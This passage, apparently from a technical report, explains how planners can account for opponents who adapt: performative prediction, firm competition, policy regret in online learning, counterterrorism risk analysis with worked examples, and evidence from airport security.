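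Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable point if ε < γ/β. The *sensitivity* ε limits how far the cases move for each unit of change in the model. They measure this movement as the smallest average distance the cases would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The loss curves around its lowest point at least as sharply as γ, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the model or the case changes. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the coin example, γ and β are both 2 and ε is 0.2, so the distance shrinks to a fifth each time, from 25 percentage points to 5 and then to 1.

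If the response is stronger, retraining may never settle. Suppose the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half, and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who retrains will alternate between 0 and 1 and be completely wrong every time, like the guard who always covers the door that was tried last. No forecast is stable, but the best is one half, which cuts the loss from 1 to 0.25. The condition on ε can't be relaxed in general, because Perdomo and colleagues give counterexamples for every value of ε from γ/β upwards. If the loss has no minimum curvature, retraining can oscillate forever even when the response is tiny.

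A planner may not need to anticipate a weak response. Perdomo and colleagues show that every stable point lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal point, where L bounds how fast the loss changes as the case changes. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable points can still have much higher performative risk than optimal ones. They identify conditions under which this risk is convex, so that any local minimum is also a global one, and give algorithms that search for the optimum directly.

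Later papers extend the framework. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) treats the data as depending on a network's predictions rather than its parameters, and uses retraining to look for stable points. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses how to detect changes that predictions cause in a stream of data. A planner needs to know about such changes before deciding whether to model a response.

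The basic framework also assumes that the same model always produces the same cases. It therefore leaves out people who take time to adapt or who remember how the planner treated them before.

### Two firms and one price

The gain from anticipation is easy to calculate in a textbook example from economics. Two firms sell the same product and have no costs. The price is 12 minus their total output. If the firms produce a and b units, the first earns a(12 − a − b). With b fixed, this is highest at a = 6 − b/2, which is the first firm's best response. The second firm's best response is b = 6 − a/2.

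Suppose both firms keep reacting to each other. If the first starts with no output, the second produces 6. The first replies with 3, the second with 4.5, the first with 3.75, and so on until they reach a stable equilibrium in which each produces 4. The price is then 4, and each earns 16.

Now suppose the first firm anticipates the second firm's reply. It substitutes b = 6 − a/2 into its profit and gets a(6 − a/2), which is highest at a = 6. The second firm then produces 3, the price is 3, and the first firm earns 18. The table shows this outcome and some others used later.

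| Outputs (first, second) | Price | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 and 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| 6 and 4 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| 4.5 and 3 | 4.5 | 20.25 | 13.5 |
| 6 and 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Six units is a poor choice for a firm that takes its rival's output as given. If the rival produces 3, the first firm could cut back to 4.5 and earn 20.25. But the rival would then raise its output to 3.75, and the first firm's profit would fall to about 16.9. The extra profit therefore depends on the first firm continuing to produce 6, even though cutting back would earn more in any single period, and on the rival believing that it will. If both firms try to lead, they produce 12 units between them and earn nothing.

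### How speed decides who leads

In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue that which side leads depends on how often each side updates. If one firm can change its output only once a year and the other can change it every week, the weekly firm has time to settle on its best response. Almost all of the slower firm's profit for the year then depends on that response, so it faces the leader's problem.

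Zrnic and colleagues study an institution that classifies people who can alter what it sees. If a company leaves its spam filter unchanged for months, spammers will write messages that get past that filter. But if the company retrains the filter every few hours and spammers revise their messages once a week, the current filter hardly matters to them. They should choose messages that will do well after the filter has responded. The company then ends up following the spammers, like a guard who rushes each night to the door that was tried last. The researchers also cite ride-sharing drivers who went offline together so that the pricing program would raise fares.

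They prove that, under certain conditions, a slow institution ends up at the outcome it would reach by setting its rule first and having people respond, while a fast one ends up at the outcome where people move first and it responds. These conditions include that the two speeds are far enough apart and that both sides learn well enough from experience. The slow institution also has to experiment. In their method, it tries a slightly altered rule, waits while people adapt, records the loss and adjusts the rule accordingly. This teaches it how people respond to new policies, which it can't learn from a record of one policy.

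The first firm gains by leading, and the second loses 7 by following. In other games, following is better. When one side's gain is always the other's loss, the follower does at least as well as the leader because it sees the leader's choice first. Zrnic and colleagues also found cases where both sides are better off when the people lead. Suppose an institution predicts an outcome from one measurement, each person can inflate the measurement by up to 2 units, and people want high predictions. A simple case of their formula, where the true relation has a slope of 1, gives the following results.

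| | Institution leads | People lead |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation of the measurement | 2 | 1 |
| Weight the institution puts on it | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| People's gain in predicted outcome | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Institution's avoidable loss | 0.4 | 0.25 |

When the institution leads, people take its rule as fixed and inflate the measurement as much as they can, so the institution does best by almost ignoring the measurement. When the people lead, they hold back, because they expect the institution to trust the measurement less if they inflate it more. If people can inflate it by at most 1 unit, the order of play makes no difference. The model treats the population as choosing one shift together. It is less clear that separate individuals would hold back, since each would gain by inflating a little more while the others didn't. The accompanying experiments are simulations with 100 data points, and Zrnic and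 colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet fully understand how the reversed order affects the people involved.

### Regret and policy regret

A planner can also judge its performance afterwards by asking how much better an alternative would have done. In *online learning*, the study of algorithms that make repeated decisions as results come in, the usual measure of this is *regret*. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) argue in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that regret loses much of its meaning when the opponent adapts.

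In their setting, the player chooses an action X_t in each of T rounds and suffers a loss between 0 and 1. The loss function f_t can depend on every action so far, which is how the adversary's reactions enter. The player sees only the loss it suffers, and never learns what other actions would have cost. The standard regret, compared with the best single action y, is

Regret = max_y E[ Σ_t f_t(X_1, …, X_t) − Σ_t f_t(X_1, …, X_{t−1}, y) ].

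In the second sum, the adversary has seen the player's real actions up to round t − 1, and the player then takes y in round t. Adding this up over all rounds describes a player who takes y every time while the adversary goes on reacting to the original actions. No player could do this, unless the adversary somehow failed to notice. *Policy regret* compares the player with something that could have happened:

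Policy regret = E[ Σ_t f_t(X_1, …, X_t) ] − min_y Σ_t f_t(y, …, y).

Here the adversary sees y in every earlier round too, and reacts to that.

Standard regret and policy regret can differ widely in the example of the two firms. Suppose the second firm always chooses its best response to the first firm's previous output. If the first firm produces 4, its standard regret is zero, because no other output earns more than 16 against a rival producing 4. Its policy regret grows by 2 a period, because a steady output of 6 would have earned 18 a period after the first. If the first firm produces 6, its policy regret is essentially zero, but its standard regret is 2.25 a period, because another output would earn 20.25 instead of 18 if the rival's output stayed the same. An adviser trying to reduce standard regret would therefore steer the firm away from producing 6, which is the better policy.

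An algorithm can even achieve low standard regret by making its alternatives perform badly. Arora and colleagues describe an action that always provokes the adversary into assigning every action a loss of 1 in the next round. A player who keeps choosing it suffers this maximum loss in nearly every round, but any alternative would have done just as badly in the same round, so the regret hardly grows.

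Whether the difference matters depends on the adversary. An *oblivious* adversary doesn't respond to the player's past actions, so the two measures are the same. Weather is the usual example. A *memory-bounded* adversary responds only to the last m actions, as the second firm does with m = 1. A fully *adaptive* adversary may respond to all of the player's past actions.

### An adversary who never forgets

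Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive adversary. Regret is sublinear if the average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

1. Take any algorithm, and pick an action y that it has some chance p of choosing in the first round. If there are k actions, at least one has a chance of 1/k or more.
2. Let every action cost 0 in the first round. If the player chose y in that round, every action costs 1 in all later rounds. If the player chose anything else, every action costs 0 for ever.
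3. The player's expected loss is p(T − 1), because with probability p it loses 1 in each of the remaining T − 1 rounds.
4. A player who took some other action throughout would lose nothing. The policy regret is therefore at least p(T − 1), which grows in proportion to T.

With two actions, p can be at least one half, so the player can expect to lose in at least half of the rounds after the first. The player's standard regret is still zero, because in each later round every action leads to the same loss. The opening mistake is like the dead ends that caused problems for FF-Replan, since the player discovers it only when it is too late to recover.

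The proof constructs a separate adversary for each algorithm, so it doesn't show that one adversary can beat every algorithm. A player who knew which first move would be punished could avoid it. But an adversary can also do harm without punishing a move for so long. A well-known algorithm called EXP3 assigns each action a probability and shifts probability towards actions that have produced smaller losses. Arora and colleagues describe an adversary who runs the same calculations and sets the loss from each action equal to EXP3's current probability of choosing it. The actions EXP3 favours then produce the largest losses, which drives it towards choosing evenly among all the actions, and its total loss grows in proportion to T. A player who stuck to any one action against the same adversary would have a total loss that grew more slowly than T.

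### Holding an action for a block of rounds

If an adversary has a limited memory, a player can learn its response to a new plan by keeping to the plan until the adversary has adjusted. If the first firm moves from the equilibrium of 4 and 4 to producing 6 units for one period, it earns 12, because the rival is still producing 4, and it would conclude that 6 is a bad idea. If it holds 6 for four periods, it earns 12, 18, 18 and 18, an average of 16.5, which is better than the 16 it was earning. A single-period trial can also make a change look better than it is. A firm producing 6 that cuts back to 4.5 for one period earns 20.25, but it can't sustain that once the rival responds.

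Arora and colleagues turn this into a general method. They take any algorithm with low standard regret and have it choose an action for a block of τ rounds. At the end of the block, the algorithm receives the average loss, as if the block had been a single round, and chooses again. If the adversary remembers m rounds, only the first m rounds of a block still reflect earlier actions. In the rest, the adversary reacts as it would to a player who had always taken the current action. The policy regret, compared with any constant action, is then at most

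τ R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ,

where R(J) is the original algorithm's regret over J rounds. The expression τ R(T/τ) is the cost of learning from fewer, longer rounds, and it rises with the length of the block. Tm/τ covers the rounds at the start of each block, and falls as blocks get longer because there are fewer of them. The final τ allows for an unfinished block at the end.

For EXP3 with k actions, R(J) is at most √(7Jk log k). A block length proportional to T^(1/3) gives the best balance, and the policy regret is then at most about (m + 1)(7k log k)^(1/3) T^(2/3). The table gives the figures for two actions and an adversary who remembers one round.

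| Rounds, T | T^(2/3) | Block length | Limit on policy regret | Limit per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 5 | 430 | 0.43 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 47 | 43,000 | 0.043 |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 470 | 4.3 million | 0.0043 |

The guarantee is weak for short contests, because its limit after 1,000 rounds is 0.43 a round and no player can lose more than 1 a round. Over a million rounds, the guarantee that allows for the adversary's reactions is roughly fourteen times looser than EXP3's limit on standard regret, which is about 3,100. But these are upper limits, and a player may do much better.

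The player doesn't have to know m, but the guarantee only applies when blocks are longer than the adversary's memory, and it weakens as m grows. A player who does know m can ignore the first m rounds of each block, so that it doesn't learn from reactions to earlier blocks. The guarantee compares the player with someone who repeats one action throughout. Arora and colleagues extend it to comparisons with players who change action a fixed number of times, but a player with low policy regret could still do much worse than one with a clever rule for responding to the adversary.

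In 2012, nobody had shown whether any method could beat the T^(2/3) rate. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) reports that Dekel and others settled this in 2014 for players who see only their own losses. Dekel and others proved that regret of order T^(2/3) is unavoidable even when the adversary remembers just one round and reacts only by adding a loss when the player changes actions.

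### When the two kinds of regret conflict

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues show that a player sometimes has to choose between low policy regret and low standard regret. In the formal version of their example, the player has two actions, which we can call keeping faith and cheating. After keeping faith twice in a row, the player earns 1/2 by keeping faith again or 1 by cheating. Any other move earns nothing.

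A player who always keeps faith earns half a point per round, the best possible average, and has no policy regret. But the player could have earned one point in any round by cheating, so its standard regret grows by half a point per round. A player who repeatedly keeps faith twice and then cheats once has no standard regret, because it cheats whenever cheating would earn more. But it averages a third of a point per round when it could have averaged half a point. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues prove that every player in this game must have one kind of regret or the other, and that this regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

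They then argue that such conflicts may not arise with opponents who pursue their own interests instead of trying to cause regret. Suppose both players in a repeated two-player game use algorithms that have low standard regret and are *stable*, meaning that their choices would have been nearly the same if the other side's last few actions had been different. EXP3 is stable, for example. Both players then have low policy regret too, because a stable opponent would barely have reacted to a short change of plan, so the impossible comparison in standard regret comes close to describing what would have happened.

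Players with low policy regret also tend towards a wider range of outcomes than players with low standard regret. Low standard regret leads in the long run to a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which no player would gain by switching to a fixed action while the others carried on as before. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues define a *policy equilibrium*, in which no player would gain from such a switch after the others had reacted. They show that every coarse correlated equilibrium can arise from a policy equilibrium, but that some policy equilibria produce outcomes that are not coarse correlated equilibria. The firms' outputs of 6 and 3 are one such outcome. The first firm would gain by cutting back if the second stayed at 3, but not once the second had adjusted its output. The second firm can't do better than 3 against a rival who always produces 6.

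The reassuring result for stable algorithms depends on how far back the comparison goes. The 2018 definition replaces only the player's last m actions, which is enough if the opponent's play depends only on the last m rounds. But the play of an opponent running EXP3 depends on a much longer history and changes slowly. Suppose the second firm moves only a little each period towards its best response. If the first firm had produced 6 instead of 4 for the last few periods, its rival would still be producing nearly 4, and the first firm would have earned about 12 a period instead of 16, so by this measure it has no regret. If it had produced 6 from the beginning, its rival would eventually have cut production to 3, and the first firm would be earning 18.

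## Defending against attackers who choose their targets

Engineers who assess a nuclear reactor list the ways it could fail, estimate the probability of each failure and multiply it by the harm that would follow. This method, *probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA), shows where money would prevent the most expected harm. In 2005, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) chose a method that relied mainly on PRA for its first national assessment of the risk of biological attacks. But guarding one city may lead a terrorist to attack a different one, whereas repairing one pipe in a reactor doesn't make another pipe more likely to crack.

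### Where attack probabilities come from

A common formula for terrorism risk is

Risk = P(A) × P(S | A) × C,

where P(A) is the probability of an attack, P(S | A) is the probability that an attack succeeds if it takes place, and C is the harm done by a successful attack. If an attack has a 10% chance of happening, half of such attacks succeed, and a success kills 200 people, the risk is 10 expected deaths.

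DHS asked an outside committee to review its assessment. The resulting book, the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), criticised both the mathematics and the treatment of terrorist behaviour. The committee wanted analysts to calculate P(A) from a model in which terrorists observe the defences and choose whatever best serves their aims.

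In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended expert estimates instead. They regard a probability as a degree of belief, which an analyst can hold about what a terrorist will do as well as about whether a pipe will fail. They point out that intelligence agencies already make such judgements, but in words that readers misunderstand. In 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible, had meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour, but the State Department had understood much lower odds. When Kent polled the other board members, their odds ranged between 80 to 20 in favour and 80 to 20 against.

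Ezell and colleagues accept that terrorists adapt, and propose that analysts estimate each probability given the current defences and re-estimate it when the defences change. They see "no fundamental difference" between this and estimating the probability of a natural disaster or a mechanical failure. They warn that it is nearly impossible to tell whether terrorists have noticed a new defence or changed their plans because of it, so they would show decision-makers the new estimates alongside the old ones.

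Analysts who revise their estimates only after a defence is in place are doing what a replanning program does, and their estimates can't help anyone choose between defences beforehand. But analysts could ask the experts how likely each attack would be under each proposed defence. Ezell and colleagues list a method of this kind, a decision tree in which the attacker's choices are chance events influenced by the defender's decision. That tree contains a strategic model, even if all its numbers come from expert judgement. The usefulness of the estimates therefore depends largely on which situations analysts ask the experts to imagine.

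### Attackers who learn before they act

In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) argue that terrorism risk differs fundamentally from the risk of natural and engineered hazards. Attackers act on what they know, which may include the defender's own analysis.

Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who has seen the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too hard. The attacker carries out the third, so the attacks the experts thought most likely never happen. Another attacker doesn't know which attacks would work and copies whichever one the defender thinks most likely to succeed. This attacker always carries out the defender's top choice, so a random ranking would have predicted the attack just as well.

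The attacker also affects P(S | A) by deciding when to strike. Suppose the chance of success changes daily, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. An attacker who waits for a chance of at least 50% will wait two days on average and succeed 75% of the time. One who waits for at least 90% will wait ten days on average and succeed 95% of the time. An analyst therefore can't say how vulnerable the target is without knowing how patient the attacker is.

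Keeping the analysis secret would stop attackers from exploiting the ranking, but Brown and Cox's main example doesn't involve a leak. An attacker who wants only to succeed can choose plan A or plan B, perhaps against two port cities. Both sides know that A has a 30% chance of working and B has a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people if there is no defence. The defender can protect one city heavily, reducing deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, reducing deaths in either to 200,000.

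A simple analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B, so the defender should put all defenses there. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. 60% of the time it would, and the attacker attacks B and succeeds. Otherwise, the attacker tries A, which works 30% of the time.

- Defending only B saves 900,000 lives in the 60% of cases where the attacker uses B. The expected saving is 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000.
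- Defending both saves 800,000 lives whichever attack succeeds. The expected saving is 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

Splitting the defence saves 36,000 more lives. The simple analysis also gives a saving of 540,000 for defending B, so the mistake can't be seen from that figure. The simple analysis leaves out the 12% chance of a successful attack on A.

The simple prediction is right if research can't change the attacker's choice. Suppose research would move B's chance of success to either 80% or 40%, and A's to either 35% or 25%. B's chance is higher than A's in every case, so the attacker always chooses B. Defending B then saves 540,000 lives, compared with 480,000 from splitting the defence.

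The table gives the expected deaths for these cases and two others. In the third row, the attacker can find out whether each plan would work, and chooses A if both would. The last row adds an attacker that Brown and Cox don't consider, who does no research but sees the defences and picks the attack with the most expected deaths.

| Attacker | No defence | Defend B only | Defend both |
|---|---|---|---|
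| Research can't change the choice | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Can find out whether B would work | 720,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Can find out whether each would work | 720,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |
| Responds to the defences | 600,000 | 300,000 | 120,000 |

Brown and Cox say the defender faces the lowest risk when the attacker can research both plans, because there is then a 28% chance that neither would work and the attacker doesn't attack. But the attacks this prevents would have failed anyway. Without a defence, expected deaths are the same whether the attacker can research both plans or only B. If the defender protects only B, expected deaths are higher when the attacker can research both.

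In the first three rows, the defences reduce deaths, but the attacker cares only about success, so the probability of each attack is the same whatever the defender does. A PRA that used the correct probabilities would recommend the right defence. Brown and Cox's example therefore shows a defender misjudging what the attacker will know, rather than an attacker adapting. In the last row, the attacker does adapt. If the defender protects only B, the attacker can expect to kill 60,000 people there or 300,000 at A, and so switches to A. Splitting the defence is then better, even though the attacker has learned nothing about which plans would work.

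The comparison also depends on the invented figures. If the attacker can research B, splitting is better only when B's initial chance of success is below about 71%. Brown and Cox recommend that a defender who doesn't know what the attacker can find out should consider all the possibilities and minimise the worst expected loss. In the table, splitting has a worst case of 144,000 deaths, compared with 342,000 for defending B. But if research can't change the attacker's choice, splitting leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than defending B.

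Brown and Cox use another invented example to show how records of past attacks can mislead. The defender sees only the totals in the first row, while the attackers know which of them are highly trained.

| Attackers | Successes with attack A | Successes with attack B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

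Attack B works better for both groups, but the totals make the defender look four times as vulnerable to A, only because elite attackers nearly always chose it. If the defender strengthens the defences against A and the attackers switch to B, each group's success rate will roughly double. As in the Lucas critique, the record reflects choices that a new policy would change. The example is a little strained, since it relies on only eleven elite attacks of type B, and Brown and Cox don't explain why elite attackers kept choosing A if they knew that B worked better.

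### Spreading a defence and changing the attacker's effort

*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compares the best ways to divide a defence budget against chance and against an adversary, assuming that a defence's effect is proportional to its cost. The defender should concentrate on the sites where spending has the highest impact if the threat is chance, but spread the money to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites if the threat is an adversary. Neither solution matches the common practice of giving each site a proportional share.

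Suppose three towns would lose $12 million, $8 million and $4 million in a disaster. The government has six units of protection, each of which cuts one town's loss by $1 million. A flood would hit one town, with probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30% respectively. A saboteur would see the defences and attack the town that would still lose the most.

| Units for each town | Remaining losses ($m) | Expected flood loss ($m) | Loss from sabotage ($m) |
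|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12, 8, 4 | 7.6 | 12 |
| 0, 6, 0 | 12, 2, 4 | 4.6 | 12 |
| 5, 1, 0 | 7, 7, 4 | 6.1 | 7 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 9, 6, 3 | 5.7 | 9 |

Against the flood, every unit should go to the second town, because a unit there has a 50% chance of being useful. That plan doesn't reduce the loss from sabotage. The best plan against the saboteur lowers the largest possible loss until two towns are equally attractive targets, and it gives the third town nothing. The proportional plan in the last row does worse against each threat than the best plan for that threat.

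Extra spending on defence can also make an attacker try harder or give up, as Zhuang and Bier (2007) show in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*. Suppose a defender spends d, an attacker spends a, and the attack succeeds with probability a/(a + d). If success is worth 100 to the attacker, the most profitable amount to spend is √(100d) − d, which rises until d reaches 25, then falls to zero at d = 100 and stays there.

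| Defender's spending | Attacker's effort | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 90% |
| 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 49 | 21 | 30% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% |

A defender who raises spending from 1 to 25 and expects the attacker's effort to stay at 9 will predict that the attacker's chance of success will fall to 26%. It falls only to 50%, because the attacker tries harder. If the defender then raises spending from 25 to 49 and again assumes that effort won't change, they will predict a 34% chance, but the true figure is 30% because the attacker reduces their effort. Ignoring adaptation can therefore make a defence look either better or worse than it is.

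Zhuang and Bier intend their model to give qualitative insights and doubt that anyone will use it for specific decisions, because its inputs are hard to estimate. Defence is only one of the policies that could change an attacker's choice. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) describes game models in which a government first protects targets, attacks the terrorists' resources or makes non-violent action easier, and the terrorists then choose their campaign.

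### Attackers who may not respond

Critics of game theory object that it credits terrorists with too much knowledge and calculation. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, allow for this by assuming that the attacker is strategic with probability q. A strategic attacker sees the defences and chooses the target with the largest expected loss. A non-strategic attacker chooses target i with a fixed probability h_i, whatever the defences are. If target i is worth x_i and an attack on it would succeed with probability p_i, the defender's expected loss is

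q · max_i (p_i x_i) + (1 − q) · Σ_i h_i p_i x_i.

Shan and Zhuang applied the model to 47 US urban areas, using published estimates of property losses and the $675 million in grants that DHS gave these areas in 2004. In one version, spending about $69 million on a city halves the chance of a successful attack there, and a non-strategic attacker is equally likely to strike New York or Chicago. The table shows the best plan for a government that is sure the attacker is non-strategic and for one sure the attacker is strategic. All figures are in millions of dollars.

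| | Loss if undefended | Spending if attacker assumed non-strategic | Spending if attacker assumed strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 413 | 400 | 298 |
| Chicago | 115 | 273 | 171 |
| San Francisco | 57 | 0 | 100 |
| Washington | 36 | 0 | 54 |
| Los Angeles | 34 | 0 | 49 |
| Philadelphia | 21 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first plan leaves an expected loss of $7.5 million if the attacker is non-strategic, but $57 million if the attacker is strategic, because it leaves San Francisco undefended. The second plan leaves an expected loss of $20.9 million in either case. If q is the probability that the attacker is strategic, the plans do equally well when 57q + 7.5(1 − q) = 20.9, which gives a q of about 0.27. A government should therefore plan for a strategic attacker unless it is at least 73% sure that the attacker is non-strategic.

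If strategic and non-strategic attackers are equally likely, the ideal plan is a compromise with an expected loss of $20.5 million. Planning for a strategic attacker raises that loss by only about $0.4 million, while planning for a non-strategic one raises it by almost $12 million. The 73% threshold was the lowest in Shan and Zhuang's main set of cases. It fell as low as about 58% when they varied the budget, and they acknowledge that it can be below 50% in extreme cases. If a non-strategic attacker is equally likely to strike any of the 47 areas, both beliefs lead to the same plan, so holding the wrong one doesn't increase the loss.

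The actual grants went to all 47 areas, but New York received $47 million, or 7% of the total, compared with 44% in the plan for a strategic attacker. If the grants were the only defence and worked as well as this version of the model assumes, an attack on New York would still cause an expected loss of about $258 million. That figure is not a forecast, because Shan and Zhuang chose their values for the effectiveness of spending as an illustration. They also assume that a strategic attacker sees all the defences and values the cities exactly as the government does, and that the government knows which cities a non-strategic attacker would favour.

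### Estimating an attacker's aims

*Adversarial risk analysis* does not assume that the defender knows what the attacker wants. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, Rios and Rios Insua object to the usual game-theoretic assumption of *common knowledge*, under which each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, or at least both sides assign the same probabilities to them. Terrorists and governments try to conceal this information. Rios and Rios Insua keep attack probabilities, as Ezell and colleagues do, but derive them from the attacker's decision, as the National Research Council's committee wanted.

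1. Describe the attacker's decision as the defender understands it.
2. Give a range of possible values to each of the attacker's aims and beliefs.
3. Pick a value from each range at random, work out the attacker's best choice, and repeat many times. The share of runs in which the attacker chooses a particular attack is the probability of that attack.
4. Choose the defence that gives the best expected result under these probabilities.

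In their example, a government decides whether to put undercover marshals on flights. An attempted hijacking would succeed 10% of the time with marshals and 80% without. The government scores the results from 0 to 100, taking the cost of marshals into account. With marshals, a successful hijacking scores 0 and any other result scores 80. Without them, the scores are 10 and 100. If the probability that terrorists attempt a hijacking is h, the expected score is 80 − 8h with marshals and 100 − 72h without. Marshals are therefore worthwhile if h is above about 31%.

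To estimate h, the government considers what the terrorists might want. In one run, success might be worth 80 to them, failure 0 and staying at home 30, and they might expect to succeed 20% of the time against marshals and 80% otherwise. If they think there is a 50% chance of marshals, a hijacking attempt is worth 40 to them on average, so they make it. If they think the chance is 90%, an attempt is worth about 21, so they stay at home. The government therefore has to estimate what the terrorists believe about its decision, which may depend on what they think the government believes about them. Rios and Rios Insua continue adding layers of beliefs about beliefs until the government has no more information, then use a distribution that favours no particular answer and check how much it affects the result.

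The marshals are undercover, so terrorists can respond only to what they believe about the marshals. If terrorists could see a defence, the government would need to calculate an attack probability for each defence it might choose. The method still depends on expert judgement for its ranges, and it assumes that attackers choose whatever best serves their aims. But the experts no longer have to guess the attack probability directly, so other analysts can see which belief about the attacker produced that probability.

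### Metal detectors and hijackings

The best-known field evidence on attackers switching targets comes from aircraft hijackings, which fell sharply after US airports introduced metal detectors in 1973. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) asked what happened to other kinds of attack. They used quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and a *vector autoregression*, a statistical model that predicts the number of attacks of each type from recent numbers of every type. They tested whether these numbers shifted when each of six policies took effect.

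They found strong evidence that some types of attack replace each other and that others rise and fall together. Metal detectors reduced hijackings, but the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* reports that Enders found kidnappings and other hostage-taking replaced them one for one. Enders's explanation is that when one type of attack becomes more expensive, a group with limited resources will switch to a similar one.

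The fall in hijackings doesn't by itself show adaptation, because a detector can stop an armed passenger who hasn't changed plans. A rise in kidnappings is harder to explain this way. But Enders and Sandler counted attacks and didn't track whether particular groups switched methods. Something else that happened at about the same time could have increased kidnappings, so their result is consistent with adaptation but isn't direct evidence of it.

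Later reviews add only limited evidence. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website, describes an analysis by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley that combined five studies. It found that increased airport security was associated with about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per unit of time. Four of the studies used data from between 1968 and 1988, so the five are not independent tests. Public Safety Canada, summarising a systematic review, reports that there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counterterrorism policies.

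Some evidence also counts against a simple account in which terrorists switched away from hijacking. *Testing a rational choice model* found that the policies it examined made hijackings by non-terrorists less likely but had no such effect on hijackings by terrorists. If terrorists went on hijacking aircraft as before, the policies gave them little reason to take up kidnapping. The study also found that fewer hijackers tried to reach Cuba after Cuba made hijacking a crime. This is closer to direct evidence of adaptation, because a Cuban law can't physically stop anyone from seizing an aircraft elsewhere and works only if hijackers consider the consequences.

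Punishment may also explain part of the fall in US hijackings. In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking*, Landes (1978) reports that the share of hijackers caught within a year dropped to 15% in 1968 and rose to 60% in 1972. From 1973 to 1976, when airports had metal detectors, the authorities caught every hijacker. People who gave up hijacking for fear of prison would have been adapting to the risk of capture, not necessarily to the detectors.

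Other data show that terrorists choose their targets, which does not by itself show that they respond to a defence. *How Does Terrorism Risk Vary Across Space And Time?* examines attacks in Israel from 1949 to 2004 and finds that terrorists were more likely to strike places that were easy to reach from their bases or close to centres of government. A long period without an attack was a sign of lower risk in most places, but of higher risk in important ones such as regional and national capitals. Clauset (2010) found that the expectation of countermeasures affected how Palestinian groups behaved in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, and that the relationships in the data often changed over time. This is evidence that the groups planned ahead, but the changing relationships make it risky to predict future responses from past ones.

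### Varying the defence on purpose

Assigning the defence at random in an experiment can rule out many of these alternative explanations. For example, Banerjee and colleagues' experiment in India compared fixed drink-driving checkpoints with rotating ones. Suppose 90 drunk drivers use three roads each night, 30 on each, and a checkpoint stops everyone on its road. If drivers never change their routes, either kind of checkpoint stops 30 a night. If drivers learn to avoid the fixed checkpoint, it eventually stops nobody, while a rotating one they can't predict still stops 30 a night on average.

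If rotating and fixed checkpoints produced different results on otherwise similar roads, that would suggest that drivers adapt. A fall in accidents alone would be weaker evidence, because rotating checkpoints also cover roads that fixed ones never do. Counting drunk drivers on the unguarded roads would measure the adaptation directly.

Enforcement experiments with traders, such as Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's with fish vendors in Chile, also have to account for concealment. If an inspector finds nothing illegal on a stall, the vendor may be honest or may have known when to expect an inspection. To tell which, researchers need a measure that vendors don't recognise as an inspection, such as a purchase by someone posing as an ordinary customer.

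## When a planner can safely ignore the opponent's strategy

Finding out how people adapt takes experiments, time and money, and some planners don't need to know. In a few kinds of problem, one policy is best whatever the opponent does, or the planner can limit losses without predicting what the opponent will do. In others, a forecast would improve the plan too little to justify the effort.

### Dominant actions

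An action is *dominant* if it does at least as well as every other available action, whatever the opponent does. In symbols, s* is dominant when u(s*, t) ≥ u(s, t) for every available action s and every opponent action t, where u is the planner's payoff. A planner that has a dominant action gains nothing by predicting what the opponent will do, because that action is a best response to every t.

The standard example is the *second-price auction*, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Each bidder submits one sealed bid. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth £100 to one bidder. The table shows what that bidder gains from three possible bids.

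| Highest rival bid | Bid £80 | Bid £100 | Bid £120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £70 | £30 | £30 | £30 |
| £90 | 0 | £10 | £10 |
| £110 | 0 | 0 | −£10 |

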